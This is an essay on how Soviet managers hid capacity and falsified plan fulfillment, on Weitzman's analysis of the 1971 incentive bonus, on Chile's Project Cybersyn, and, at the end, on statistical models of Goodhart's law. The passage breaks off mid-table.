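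These systems made paperwork faster without making it simpler. *Cybernetics Behind the Curtain* quotes Gerovitch as writing that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start producing an ordinary flat iron. The software also conflicted with what managers wanted. Its designers meant it to minimize inventories, but managers hoarded supplies because they could not rely on deliveries. It also needed a realistic estimate of the factory's capacity, but a manager who supplied one could expect a higher target the next year.

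## Reporting to a target: how Soviet managers met and falsified the plan

Some Soviet managers hid spare capacity from the planning software. This was sensible, because the state used the figures they supplied both to draw up the plan and to judge the managers. Others met their targets with goods that customers did not want, and some reported goods that did not exist.

### What one percentage point was worth

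*Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) describes how a target reached a factory. The Politburo set broad priorities, and planners turned these into output quotas for each ministry and region. Ministries and local authorities then divided the quotas among factories, farms and building sites. Industrial quotas were usually in rubles, at prices the planners fixed, while quotas for food and timber were in units of weight or volume. The state judged and paid an enterprise and its managers by its main success indicator, the share of its quota that it fulfilled.

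Soviet emigrants told the American economist Joseph Berliner that a factory director whose monthly output fell a single percentage point short of the target lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases as much as 200 percent. For a director with a salary of 1,000 rubles and a 30 percent bonus, going from 99 to 100 percent of the plan adds 300 rubles, while improving from 90 to 99 percent adds nothing. The rest of the management team shared in these gains, so the people best placed to notice a false report also had a reason to keep quiet.

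Meeting the plan also depended heavily on luck. Promised supplies might not arrive, and a ministry could suddenly raise the quota. If a factory had reached only 97 percent of its quota by the last day of the month, through no fault of its own, the director still had to come up with the other 3 percent somehow.

### Meeting the target with the wrong goods

Alec Nove, the economist who counted 12 million Soviet products, also documented what factories did when a target measured only one aspect of a product. Steel mills with targets in tons rolled their sheets too thick, because thick sheet needs less rolling and earned the same credit per ton. A thousand tons of steel makes about 64,000 square meters of sheet at a thickness of 2 millimeters, but only 51,000 at 2.5 millimeters, so a customer who wanted to cover a surface got a fifth less area from the thicker sheet. Factories made paper and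 window glass too heavy for the same reason.

The most famous example, a factory that met its tonnage target by making one gigantic nail, comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, though people often repeat it as fact. The real cases were less absurd and harder to stop. If a factory added weight by making its steel sheets half a millimeter too thick, customers could still use them and, with steel in short supply, would probably accept them.

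Changing the unit did not solve the problem. A target in square meters would have rewarded sheets that were too thin, and a target in rubles encouraged factories to use expensive materials, which raised the value of the finished product. Economists later called this a multitask problem, because paying for one measurable task draws effort away from the others. Nove's cases cannot be used to estimate how much of Soviet output suffered this way, because many came from the Soviet press, which printed complaints that suited current policy.

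### The ratchet effect

Planners usually began next year's target from this year's output. A manager who produced 110 against a target of 100 could earn an extra bonus once and then face a target of 110 or more every year afterward. Managers therefore held back good performance to avoid raising the next target, a response known as the ratchet effect.

Harrison's archival cases offer evidence that managers feared beating the plan would bring them a higher target. In 16 of the cases, investigators recorded the percentage of the plan that a dishonest manager had claimed. The lowest claim was 100 percent, and the median was 100.9. Since these managers were inventing output, they could as easily have claimed 120 percent and collected the generous rewards for beating the plan. Fear of a higher target is a good explanation for why they didn't, though a bigger lie would also have been easier to catch.

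Managers also hid machines, land and even workers as insurance against failed deliveries, just as they hoarded supplies. A textile factory near Vladimir fulfilled its plan with equipment it was not supposed to have. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan planted land it had not declared, which made its yields look higher. Party investigators recorded only five frauds of this kind, and Harrison suspects there were so few because the insurance usually worked. In all five cases, the manager was also breaking other rules, and an insider complained.

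Hidden capacity left planners with false figures, but it protected a factory's customers as well as its bonus.

### Kantorovich's method in the factory

A manager who adopted a better method could also get into trouble, as the history of Leonid Kantorovich's work on cutting materials suggests. In an example from his 1939 booklet, a workshop has bars 7.4 meters long and needs 100 pieces each of 2.9, 2.1 and 1.5 meters. The obvious plan is to cut one piece of each length from every bar, which uses 100 bars and leaves 90 meters of scrap. The best plan combines the lengths in three ways, uses 90 bars and leaves 16 meters of scrap.

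The workshop saves a tenth of its metal and produces 82 percent less scrap. If it has a target for delivering scrap, it could now miss that target. It may also have trouble the following year if the ministry asks it to save another tenth, because it is already using the best possible cutting plan.

Gardner heard the story of the Egorov railroad car works secondhand. The new method there supposedly deprived steel plants of scrap and got Kantorovich summoned to party headquarters. Kantorovich's own account confirms only part of this. In the preface to a 1951 book, which Uchoa and Sadykov (2024) translate in full in *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*, he wrote that his colleague Viktor Zalgaller had tested the methods at the plant in 1948 and 1949 with active help from its technologists, foremen and workers. Kantorovich mentioned no trouble over scrap, but he would have been unlikely to complain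 about the plan in a manual for engineers published under Stalin.

The best evidence for a conflict comes from the mathematician Anatoly Vershik, who attended Kantorovich's lectures in the 1950s. In *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming* (2007), he recalls that proposals for optimal cutting clashed with a bonus for people who collected more waste for recycling, but he does not say where this happened. Scientific Russia, a popular science site, reports without a source that the Leningrad carriage works missed its scrap plan and also had to beat an already optimal result the next year. It is therefore fairly safe to say that scrap bonuses got in the way of better cutting, but no primary account confirms the anecdotes about the summons and the missed plan at Egorov.

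Vershik writes that other factories resisted as well, including a locomotive plant in Kolomna. He overstates the case when he concludes that the Soviet system was "organically unable to accept any innovations", because he also describes one that it accepted. In about 1959 officials asked Kantorovich to work out new taxi fares. A team of 15 to 20 mathematicians produced recommendations within a week, and in 1961 the government adopted them, including an initial charge for every ride. Vershik says the team also predicted passengers' response accurately. The state could accept a calculated answer when it had asked for one, and in this case no factory stood to lose a bonus.

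### Fictitious output

*Pripiski*, from a verb meaning "to add on", were fictitious goods that managers added to their reports of plan fulfillment. For decades Western scholars had to study them through the censored press and interviews with emigrants. Most of the emigrants agreed that small lies were common and large ones rare. A former ministry official said that no serious person would falsify a report, because "Everyone is checking up all the time."

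Harrison tested this view against two sets of secret records. The first comes from trials that followed a July 1946 government decree against pripiski, which criticized prosecutors and courts for being too lenient. Courts around the country held 160 trials between October 1946 and June 1947, and justice ministries sent Moscow short summaries of 59. The second set comes from the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members, as nearly all managers were. Its files contain 101 complaints of plan fraud between 1943 and 1962, of which investigators substantiated 88 and rejected 13.

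| | Trials, 1946–47 | Party investigations, 1943–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| Mean fraud as a share of the plan | 25% | 22% |
| Median fraud as a share of the plan | 22% | 16% |
| Cases that give this share | 10 | 29 |
| Mean loss to the state | 124,000 rubles | 1.7 million rubles |
| Mean number of people accused | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Mean distance from Moscow | 1,675 km | 807 km |

These frauds were much larger than the witnesses had suggested. For comparison, the average monthly wage in 1946 was about 570 rubles. The frauds in the party investigations lasted between seven and eight months on average, so constant checking did not uncover them quickly.

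But the averages come from few cases, and officials did not choose those cases at random. The Russian justice ministry summarized only about a quarter of its 121 trials, and Harrison thinks it probably picked the more serious or complicated ones. The party commission received more than 10,000 petitions of all kinds each year in the late 1950s and investigated about 1,000. The records show that some managers could falsify a fifth or a quarter of a plan and get away with it for months, but we cannot conclude from them that a typical Soviet factory exaggerated its output that much.

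Harrison argues that the true number of minor frauds was at least a hundred times the number in the files. He bases this partly on surveys of scientists, in which 2 percent admitted to fabricating data and 34 percent to lesser offenses. The figure is a rough guess, because Soviet managers worked under very different pressures, but it agrees with what the emigrants said about small lies.

### How buyers and superiors helped

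A factory that reported goods it hadn't made still had a customer expecting them, so large frauds usually needed the buyer's silence. They often also needed help from local officials, whose own careers depended on their region's results. About one in five of the people accused in the party investigations were local party or government officials, and another 8 percent worked for buyers. Prosecutors seldom put the officials on trial, and only about 5 percent of defendants in the court cases were officials.

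The simplest scheme was to borrow output from the next month. On August 31, 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, told Moscow that it had met its August plan. It finished the August tanks on September 15, so at the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to build. The provincial party secretary told the director to catch up by October 5. On October 2 the factory reported 100.3 percent for September, and it finished the September tanks on October 15. The scheme was probably exposed because the minister congratulated the factory on winning third prize in a national competition, and the workers grumbled that they hadn't earned it.

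The army did get those tanks, about two weeks late, but other schemes left people with much less. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev promised to end the housing shortage within 10 to 12 years, and Cheliabinsk began a large building program. In the last days of 1960, city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, though they lacked floors, plaster, water, drains or heating, and some had no roofs. The city had done much the same before, and had to spend 11 million rubles repairing housing it had added in 1959. City officials had illegally reduced the 1959 plan, then shared a bonus of a million rubles for meeting it.

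The apartment blocks fall between poor quality and outright fraud, because they existed but nobody could reasonably call them homes. A false report is easier to expose when it affects people who can complain, and in this case investigators looked into the program after angry residents made it a public scandal.

Some farm frauds involved no delivery at all. In November 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms promised to "store" until spring. The state procurement office paid 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms had to buy them back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, or 1.4 million rubles. On paper, the farms had supplied the potatoes and the procurement office had bought and resold them at the expected margin, so both had met their plans. The farms had lost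 720,000 rubles, and industrial towns in eastern Ukraine had gone without the food.

An auditor who compared the two sets of accounts would have found they matched. Checking one report against another works only if the people who write them have different interests, and here the seller, the buyer and the local party all wanted the same number.

### The Riazan affair

The largest known fraud began with an impossible target. In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which would require annual deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader of Riazan, a rural province southeast of Moscow, promised enormous increases. Khrushchev endorsed the promises in public, and other provinces followed with their own.

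At first Riazan reported astonishing deliveries. Some of the meat came from slaughtering huge numbers of animals, including horses, at the expense of later years. Officials also counted future deliveries as already made, and sent the same meat around again to count it twice. Harrison documents the same practice on a smaller scale in Kalinin province, where a district short of its dairy quota sent farm agents to buy products from shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then sold them to the state at a loss, as if they had made them. This added only 1.5 tons toward a plan of 38.4 tons, and shoppers in the towns lost the same amount.

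One province could cover its shortfall by buying from its neighbors, but not every province could do so at once. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk, whose figures Harrison cites, found that on October 1, 1960, Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. On many farms, peasants stopped coming to work because nobody could pay them. The affair became a public scandal in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, according to Harrison, and Moscow disgraced other regional leaders. In May a new decree set penalties of up to three years in prison for false accounting.

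Harrison argues that the lies did some good. If Larionov had tried to meet the target honestly, he would have had to slaughter even more animals, and Soviet consumers would have had less meat for longer. This holds for the choice Larionov faced once he had made his promise. But the early false reports also made the target look attainable, encouraged other provinces to promise more and delayed the correction.

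The affair also affects how much anyone can trust Soviet growth figures. In 1956 Nove proposed what became known as the law of equal cheating. If true output rises from 100 to 105 and managers inflate it by 10 percent each year, they report 110 and then 115.5. Reported output is too high, but the growth rate of 5 percent is correct. If they instead inflate the second year's output by 20 percent, they report 126, and growth appears to be almost 15 percent.

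Harrison's cases suggest that the amount of cheating varied over time, since they peak during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. A crackdown can create a false peak by catching more people, but it should also lower the average loss by catching smaller offenders. In these files, the average loss was higher in years with more cases, so crackdowns alone probably do not explain the peaks. The commission later apologized for neglecting the problem in the late 1950s. Harrison concludes that fraud probably did not distort long-run growth much, though it may have made figures for individual years unreliable.

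### Why the state put up with it

Courts punished fraud harshly during the campaign of 1946 and 1947. They convicted 242 of the 249 people charged in its first four months, and sentenced four to death. The average sentence rose by about five months with each additional defendant in a case, which suggests that judges treated conspiracy as a crime in its own right. Sentences were also longer farther from Moscow and outside Russia, which Harrison takes as a sign that well-connected or more valuable managers had some protection.

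In ordinary years, though, little happened to people who were caught. The party settled four out of five cases with a transfer to another job or something milder, and considered prosecution in only about one in seven. Harrison found no relationship between the size of a fraud and the punishment. Experienced managers were hard to replace, and their superiors had often benefited from the same false reports. Leaders also knew that some plans were impossible, and tolerating a false report spared them from admitting it.

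Strong rewards for hitting a target seem to encourage false accounts in other economies too. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 6.6 percent of companies that paid senior executives no performance bonus had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 percent of companies where more than half of executive pay depended on performance. The companies may have differed in other ways, so the bonuses did not necessarily cause the gap, but it is consistent with the Soviet record.

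### Paying managers to tell the truth

In 1971 Soviet planners introduced a bonus meant to make managers reveal what their factories could produce. The American economist Weitzman worked out its logic in *The new Soviet incentive model*. Planners kept targets instead of just paying for output because they needed to know in advance roughly what each factory would deliver. A shortage of one component could stop other factories, and an unexpected surplus might be almost worthless.

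Under the new rules, planners first gave an enterprise a tentative target and a base bonus. The enterprise could then promise a higher or lower figure. It earned a set amount for each unit it promised above the tentative target. The instructions required the reward for each unit produced beyond the promise to be at least 30 percent smaller than that amount, and the penalty for each unit of shortfall to be at least 30 percent larger.

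Suppose the base bonus is 10, the tentative target is 100, and the factory can make 110. The bonus rises by 0.3 for each unit promised above the target and by 0.2 for each unit made above the promise, and it falls by 0.5 for each unit short of the promise. The manager gets the largest bonus, 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13, by accurately promising 110. Promising only 100 and then making 110 brings 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12, and promising 120 but making 110 brings 10 + 0.3 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 11.

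A manager who isn't sure what the factory can make should promise somewhat less than the most likely outcome. Weitzman showed that the three rates determine the probability that the factory will meet the best promise. Here that probability is (0.5 − 0.3) ÷ (0.5 − 0.2), or two-thirds. If output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 120, the manager should promise about 107. A higher penalty leads managers to promise less, which makes them more likely to meet the promise. Ideally, planners would set a high penalty for goods like steel, because a shortage would disrupt many other factories, but Weitzman found no evidence that they had seriously analyzed what the rates should be.

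The scheme was a clever way to get an honest promise for a single year, but it did not remove the ratchet effect. Suppose making 110 instead of 100 requires extra effort, which the manager counts as a loss of 1 a year, and this year's output becomes next year's tentative target. A manager who reveals the factory's full capacity gets a bonus of 13 in the first year, for a gain of 12 after subtracting the effort. After that the target is 110, so delivering 110 brings only the base bonus of 10, for a gain of 9. The table shows the manager's gain over four years.

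| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals capacity, target rises | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 39 |
| Hides capacity throughout | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Hides capacity until the last year | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 42 |
| Reveals capacity, target stays fixed | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |

A manager gets 40 by hiding capacity and 39 by revealing it. A manager who expects to leave after four years does better still by hiding it for three years and revealing it in the last, because a successor then faces the higher target. But if planners keep the tentative target at 100 whatever the factory produces, revealing capacity yields 48, much more than hiding it.

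Soviet planners seem to have understood the ratchet problem, because their rules set each year's targets and rates at the start of a five-year plan, and these were not supposed to change afterward. Weitzman thought this made the ratchet much less acute, and he left it out of his formal model because the mathematics was "very messy". *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977) takes up a two-period version in which planners adjust later targets to past performance.

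It is less clear how well the scheme worked in practice. Weitzman, writing five years after it began, cited reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding or applying it and that planners were unsure how strictly to enforce it. The instructions also let planners reassign targets in extraordinary situations, but did not clearly define those situations. Authorities had previously adjusted bonus rules when some enterprises earned much more than others. Managers who remembered this had good reason to doubt that a factory with a target of 100 would keep that target after producing 110.

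## Regulating without maximizing: Cybersyn in Chile

Soviet planners kept looking for ways to make factories produce more, while managers hid how much their factories could produce. Stafford Beer designed Chile's Project Cybersyn to leave nationalized factories alone as long as a handful of indicators stayed within an acceptable range. Chile finished only parts of the system before the coup of September 1973, and the telex machines were the most useful part.

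### Requisite variety

Beer's case for leaving factories alone rested on the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. In cybernetics, a system's variety is the number of different states it can be in. Under Ashby's law, a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances to counter. If coal may arrive late, machines may break and workers may be absent, a manager who can only order overtime will eventually face a problem that overtime can't fix.

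Suppose a ministry runs 100 factories, and each is either running normally or has one of four problems. The factories can be in 5^100 different states, a 70-digit number, and no ministry could prepare a plan for each. But if every factory has a manager who can handle its four problems, the 100 managers together have as many combinations of responses. The ministry can also reduce the variety it faces by ignoring factories that are running normally. Raúl Espejo, the engineer who directed the project in Chile, calls balancing variety in these ways "variety engineering" (Espejo (2022), in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance*).

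Local managers' decisions can still conflict. If two cement plants run short of coal, both may try to buy the same trainload, so somebody has to coordinate them.

### The Viable System Model

Beer's answer was the Viable System Model, which has five levels based on the human nervous system. In the table below, the plain names for the levels come from Espejo (2015), *The Cybersystemic Praxis Demands Governance Innovations*. The other columns follow Medina (2006), *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, and show where each level fit in a state enterprise and in the State Development Corporation, which ran the nationalized sector.

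| Level | Function | In a state enterprise | In the Development Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Implementation | Individual plants | Committees for each industry |
| 2 | Coordination | Channel for production figures | Telex network and data center |
| 3 | Cohesion | Director of operations | General management |
| 4 | Intelligence | Development and planning | Operations room and economic model |
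| 5 | Policy | Manager appointed by the government | Senior management |

The bottom three levels handle daily work, while the top two handle the future and step in only when something goes badly wrong. The same structure repeats at each scale, so each plant contains all five levels and the whole enterprise is one unit within its industry.

The second level deals with problems like the shared coal. Beer imagined a division that supplies several others and suddenly produces less. If the buyers hear only vague excuses, each will try to build up its own stock, which makes the shortage worse. Soviet managers hoarded supplies for much the same reason. Beer wanted all the buyers to receive the supplier's output figures automatically, so that they could adjust their plans before they started to compete.

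This autonomy was limited. In *Brain of the Firm*, Beer let a division do "what it likes" as long as it served the aims of the whole, accepted coordination and gave way when other divisions' needs came first. The others could even ask it to shut down.

Beer also thought that all viable organizations already worked this way, even if some levels were rudimentary. This makes the model hard to test, because if a company survived without an obvious fourth level, Beer could say that somebody there was doing the job informally. Most Chilean state enterprises had no fourth level. The model is more useful as a checklist for finding out who does each job, which is how Beer recommended using it.

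### A factory's figure

Engineers from the Development Corporation and a state technology institute visited each plant, talked to managers and workers, and drew a flow chart of how the plant turned materials into products. From this they chose about five indicators, such as energy or raw materials used, and set the normal range for each. The indicators included "social unease", measured as the share of employees absent that day. This is a weak proxy, since a flu epidemic would look the same as a labor dispute.

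Beer used three levels of output to assess a factory. Actuality is what it produces now. Capability is what it could produce now with the same resources if everyone worked at it, and potentiality is what it could produce if it also developed its resources and removed known obstacles. He used these levels instead of comparing raw tonnages or relying on profit, because neither shows whether a factory is using up its future capacity.

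Suppose a cement plant makes 300 tons a day, could make 400 with its present staff and equipment (its capability), and could make 500 with a better kiln (its potentiality). Its productivity is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75, and its latency is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. Its performance is the product of the two, 0.6.

Now suppose the manager saves money by dismissing the repair crew. Output falls to 290 tons and capability to 320. Productivity rises to 0.91, and this year's profit may rise too, but latency drops to 0.64 and performance to 0.58. Beer designed the ratios to expose this kind of cost-cutting, which tends to look good in ordinary accounts.

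The ratios depend on estimates of what the plant could do. Beer expected severe arguments over these estimates and admitted that planners would fix them "somewhat arbitrarily". He thought this did little harm as long as nobody could change them at will afterward, because changes in a ratio were more informative than its level. But a manager who persuaded the engineers at the start that the plant's potential was only 400 tons would get a performance of 0.75 for the same 300 tons. Soviet managers hid capacity in this way, and watching for changes in the ratio would not reveal it.

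Each enterprise sent its figures by telex once a day, and staff passed them to the only mainframe computer available to the project, where a set of programs called Cyberstride checked whether any change deserved attention. The programs used Bayesian forecasting, which assigns probabilities to several explanations of the data and revises those probabilities as new figures arrive. An unusual figure might be a temporary blip, a lasting jump to a new level or the start of a trend.

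For example, suppose the cement plant's productivity drops from 0.75 to 0.65 on Monday, and past records suggest that nine in ten such drops are blips. On Tuesday it is low again. If a second low figure has a 2 percent chance of following a blip and a 60 percent chance of following a lasting drop, the probability of a lasting drop rises from 10 percent to 77 percent, or (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02). The software can now raise an alert after two days, without sending alerts for blips that went away on their own.

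In Beer's design, the alert went first to the manager of the affected enterprise, who had a fixed time to deal with it. The staff told the committee for that industry only if the figure was still out of range after that. A problem that remained unsolved went to the Development Corporation's general management and finally to its senior officials. The engineers set this recovery time for each enterprise, and Beer called this "designing freedom". Officials will interfere in problems that the factory was about to solve if the period is too short, but a shortage at one plant will have stopped several others before anyone helps if it is too long.

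Officials dealing with a problem at the top level were to have two more tools. CHECO, short for "Chilean economy", was a computer simulation for trying out policies before adopting them. The operations room had seven chairs with large buttons in the armrests that changed the charts on the surrounding screens. Beer chose buttons over a keyboard because he assumed the men in the chairs couldn't type and would need a female typist to use one. He hoped committees of workers would one day use the room.

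### What worked

Cyberstride produced its first printout on March 21, 1972, in a trial run of temporary software written in London. Beer sent a colleague a telex saying, "The whole thing was impossible and we did it." The team planned to connect 30 enterprises by August. By May 1973, according to Allende's message to Congress, the project had brought in 26.7 percent of the nationalized enterprises, more than 100, which earned half of the sector's revenue. Medina adds that they were part of the system only "to some degree".

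Cybersyn's data never arrived in real time, although Beer described the system as real-time control. Espejo writes that data and reports came with a few days' delay, which the team called "almost real time". The first mainframe was so busy that processing could take more than 48 hours, and the team moved to a less crowded machine. The staff also had to keep reminding managers to send their figures.

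The government had previously waited about six months for economic statistics. From late 1972, the presidential palace received a daily report with charts of production, transport and trouble spots, based on figures only a few days old. This was fast enough to be very useful to the president, but it was too slow for factory managers, who could see problems such as an empty coal yard without a computer.

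The simulation never got past the experimental stage. It produced poor results when the team tested it on national statistics. Beer and his colleagues blamed delays in the statistics, which gave them another reason to want faster data. Flaws in the model may also have contributed.

A prototype of the operations room was ready at the end of 1972. Allende visited on December 30, sat in one of the chairs and pressed a button. The screens showed slides and were not connected to a computer. Some of the country's best graphic designers had to draw every chart by hand. The room never went into regular use, though three days before the coup Allende asked the team to move it to the presidential palace.

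### The October strike

In October 1972, some 40,000 truck owners stopped work to protest against the government, and many shopkeepers and professionals joined them. The strikers, who had substantial financial support from the United States, blocked roads and refused to carry food, fuel or raw materials. Fernando Flores, the official who had invited Beer to Chile, set up a command center in the presidential palace and others for fields such as transport, energy and health. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) reports that Cybersyn's telex machines connected many of these centers.

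Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day during the strike. Officials used it to learn which roads were open, where fuel was running out and which trucks they could still use. One official credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks whose drivers remained loyal to the government. People inside and outside the project agreed that the network had helped the government survive.

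The strike ended by November 2, after Allende brought three senior military officers into the cabinet, rather than because the government had outmaneuvered the strikers. Shalizi, in his notes on the project, concludes that the network gave the government time and a better bargaining position, but points out that nobody used Cyberstride for this and that telegrams would have worked as well. He is probably right about the software, but arranging 2,000 messages a day by telegram would have been slower, since the command centers already had telex machines.

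Ashby's law helps explain why simple messages were more useful than the models. The programs accepted only the few indicators that engineers had chosen for each factory, and none of these could describe a blocked road. A telex operator could report anything, so the network had enough variety to handle a crisis nobody had planned for.

Cybersyn also had limits. When truck owners went on strike again in August 1973, officials could still find out which roads were open, but they could not stop people from attacking the trucks, and 20 people had died by the middle of the month. The first strike had already persuaded Flores that Cybersyn could do little about runaway inflation, a lack of foreign credit or a possible coup. Beer drew almost the opposite lesson and drafted plans to extend cybernetics to distribution, consumption and the whole process of government.

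### Fears of central control

Cybersyn's computer received one set of figures a day from some of the factories and gave no orders. On January 7, 1973, however, the British newspaper *The Observer* ran the headline "Chile Run by Computer" and reported that the government had secretly begun to control the entire economy with one. The Chilean magazine *Qué Pasa* warned of a secret plan for control by computer. The American computing expert Herb Grosch was closer to the truth about the machinery. He refused to believe that Beer's team could have built a major new model in a few months with such primitive equipment.

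Beer's better reply was that his design protected autonomy. Unlike OGAS, Glushkov's plan for a Soviet network with its hub in Moscow, Cybersyn would pass most problems to the center only after the factory had failed to solve them. But according to Medina, the staff alerted the factory, the central telex room and Espejo's office at the same time. Isaquino Benadof, who headed the Chilean programming team, recalled that his office sent the results to the telex room without notifying the factory managers. Under either account, the factory lost the time it was supposed to have to fix its own problems before the center learned of them.

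The safeguard was easy to drop because it was only an office procedure. All the data already passed through one computer in Santiago, so the safeguard depended on people at the center choosing not to look. Beer warned in April 1973 that if people took his invention apart and used its tools separately, the tools could become "instruments of oppression". That year, the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both invited him to build similar systems.

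### Workers and managers

Allende had asked for a decentralizing, antibureaucratic system in which workers could participate. Beer took this seriously and argued that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than the people who worked in it. The engineers were told to choose indicators with workers' committees, and Espejo writes that they agreed on the indicators with managers and workers. But Tomás Kohn, who modeled textile factories for the project, remembered that engineers often talked down to the workers or ignored them and dealt directly with management. Medina found that most workers never knew the system existed.

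Both accounts can be true, since practice differed between plants, but there is little evidence of broad participation. The project's defenders can fairly reply that the coup came before the planned training programs could take effect. But by then the engineers had chosen the indicators for more than 100 enterprises, so workers would have learned to use a system that others had designed.

Managers knew about Cybersyn but changed little because of it. In April 1973 Kohn wrote to Beer that he had not seen "a single manager really motivated by the central concept". Managers accepted the work if it gave them better tools for traditional management, and he feared that the project might end in more bureaucracy. The manager of one appliance factory used the figures to motivate employees, but the factory dropped the project when he left.

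Espejo argues that critics wrongly focus on the project's technology, when its great contribution was the Viable System Model. He later ran a consulting firm that sold an updated version of Cyberstride to companies such as 3M and Hoechst, and found that they wanted help with their organization more than they wanted the software. This is some evidence that the model was useful, though it comes from someone whose business was applying it.

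Espejo found Uruguay's experience in the late 1980s less encouraging. Engineers there used the Chilean forecasting method to build a system for the president's office, and its influence on national decisions impressed him. But he saw no sign that the model had affected how Uruguay governed itself. The government had chosen to adopt the part of the Chilean design that produced reports, but not the part that would have shared out power.

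Shalizi thinks a completed Cybersyn would have been an early dashboard, a display that tracks indicators and flags changes. The software could alert officials to a change at a textile mill, but they still had to work out why it had happened and find another cotton supplier. This seems a fair description of what the programs could do. They were not necessarily worthless, but they did not plan the economy.

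### What the coup left unknown

After the coup, military officers questioned the team and other computer experts about Cybersyn, and one officer stabbed the operations room's slides with a knife. The new government soon lost interest. It went on to sell most of the nationalized companies, so it had no use for a system to manage them.

As a result, nobody can know whether managers would have begun to falsify their figures. Shalizi notes that Medina's book mentions no discussion of this problem, which may never have occurred to the team. Little depended on the figures in 1973, so managers had little reason to lie. Soviet managers lied once their pay and careers depended on their reports, and Chilean managers might have lied too if officials had started using Cyberstride to decide whom to reward or dismiss. We also can't tell whether the staff would have restored the factories' recovery time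 in calmer years, or whether the center would have used the data to control the factories more tightly.

*Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (Medina, 2015) treats Cybersyn as an early case of algorithmic regulation, in which software monitors a stream of data to help control an activity. Medina admits that parts of the argument are speculative because the system had no long-term record. The article draws five lessons: the state matters, older technologies have value, privacy protection prevents abuse, algorithms should be transparent, and designing technology and social arrangements together works better than relying on a technical fix.

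The Chilean evidence supports some of these lessons better than others. The telex network clearly shows the value of older technology, and the lost recovery time shows why designers need to consider office routines as well as software. The case for privacy rests more on what might have happened, because Cybersyn collected figures about factories. Beer did propose putting meters in a sample of homes so that people could signal pleasure or displeasure at televised speeches. He thought this would make the government responsive, but a government that could trace the signals could also have used them to identify its critics.

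### Who sets the bounds

Keeping indicators within bounds avoids some of the problems of maximizing. If the acceptable range for productivity is 0.7 to 0.8, the cement plant's manager gains nothing by reporting 0.95, whereas a Soviet manager with a bonus for extra output might gain from inflating the figure. The state also does not have to decide how much cement is worth a ton of steel, as long as both industries are within range.

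A manager at 0.69 still has a reason to report 0.70 to stay within the range, just as a Soviet director at 99 percent of the plan had a reason to find another 1 percent. The Chilean manager would only be avoiding a call from the ministry. Bonuses would strengthen the incentive to misreport, and employees at the appliance factory were already using the indicators as a basis for bonuses.

Beer's planning method could also have produced a ratchet effect. If a job takes two hours at full capability and productivity is one-half, the schedule allows four hours. If workers raise productivity to four-fifths, the next schedule allows only two and a half hours. Beer regarded this as accurate forecasting, but workers could easily see it as a reason not to speed up.

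Bounds also express priorities, even though they look technical. Somebody decided which problems to track, such as absences instead of injuries, how many absences were too many, and how many days a manager had to bring the number down. A narrow range for output and a wide one for absences would lead officials to put production first, much as a large weight on output would in an objective function. Few people were likely to notice these choices, because the engineers made them separately for each factory.

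The largest gap appears when several indicators are out of range and the government cannot fix them all. Beer accepted that only the top level can resolve a conflict between the needs of two divisions, but his ranges provide no method for doing so. In October 1972 the government had 200 trucks to do the work of thousands, so officials had to decide whether food, fuel or raw materials should move first.

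## Why pressure on a stated objective pulls it away from the real goal

The harder a government works to improve a figure, the less that figure may reflect the goal behind it. Someone may have overestimated the chosen option, or the objective may leave out something important. Workers may neglect whatever earns no reward, and people may change their behavior once the rule changes. Economists and computer scientists have modeled each of these. Optimizing an imperfect objective sometimes works quite well, so the models are most useful for showing which assumptions the damage depends on.

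### Picking the highest score

Suppose a ministry has to choose one project from many. Each project has a true value that nobody can see and a score, which is the true value plus an error. The values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The ministry picks the project with the highest score.

The best of 10 projects scores about 2.2 on average and is worth about 1.1, while the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. Looking at more projects roughly doubles the gap between score and worth, but the ministry still gets a much better project. Half of a high score reflects real value here because values and errors vary equally. In general, that share is the variance of the values divided by the combined variance of values and errors. General David Jones complained that American weapons seldom met their cost goals.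 This effect may be part of the reason, since a department that favors low estimates will tend to pick underestimates even if no contractor lies.

The score also becomes less informative near the top. Its correlation with true value is 0.71 across all projects but about 0.24 among those that score above 4.6. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case, because the correlation weakens while true value keeps rising. Charles Goodhart's original remark was about a statistical regularity collapsing under pressure, which can happen even when the policy is working.

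This reassuring result depends on the bell curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that among normal draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1 in 100 reach 5. A very high score therefore usually comes from a good project with a lucky estimate. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are much more common, a very high score is more likely to come from one huge error.

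Suppose one project in 1,000 also contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds 20 to its score.

| Projects compared | Winning score, normal errors | True value | Winning score, rare blunders | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
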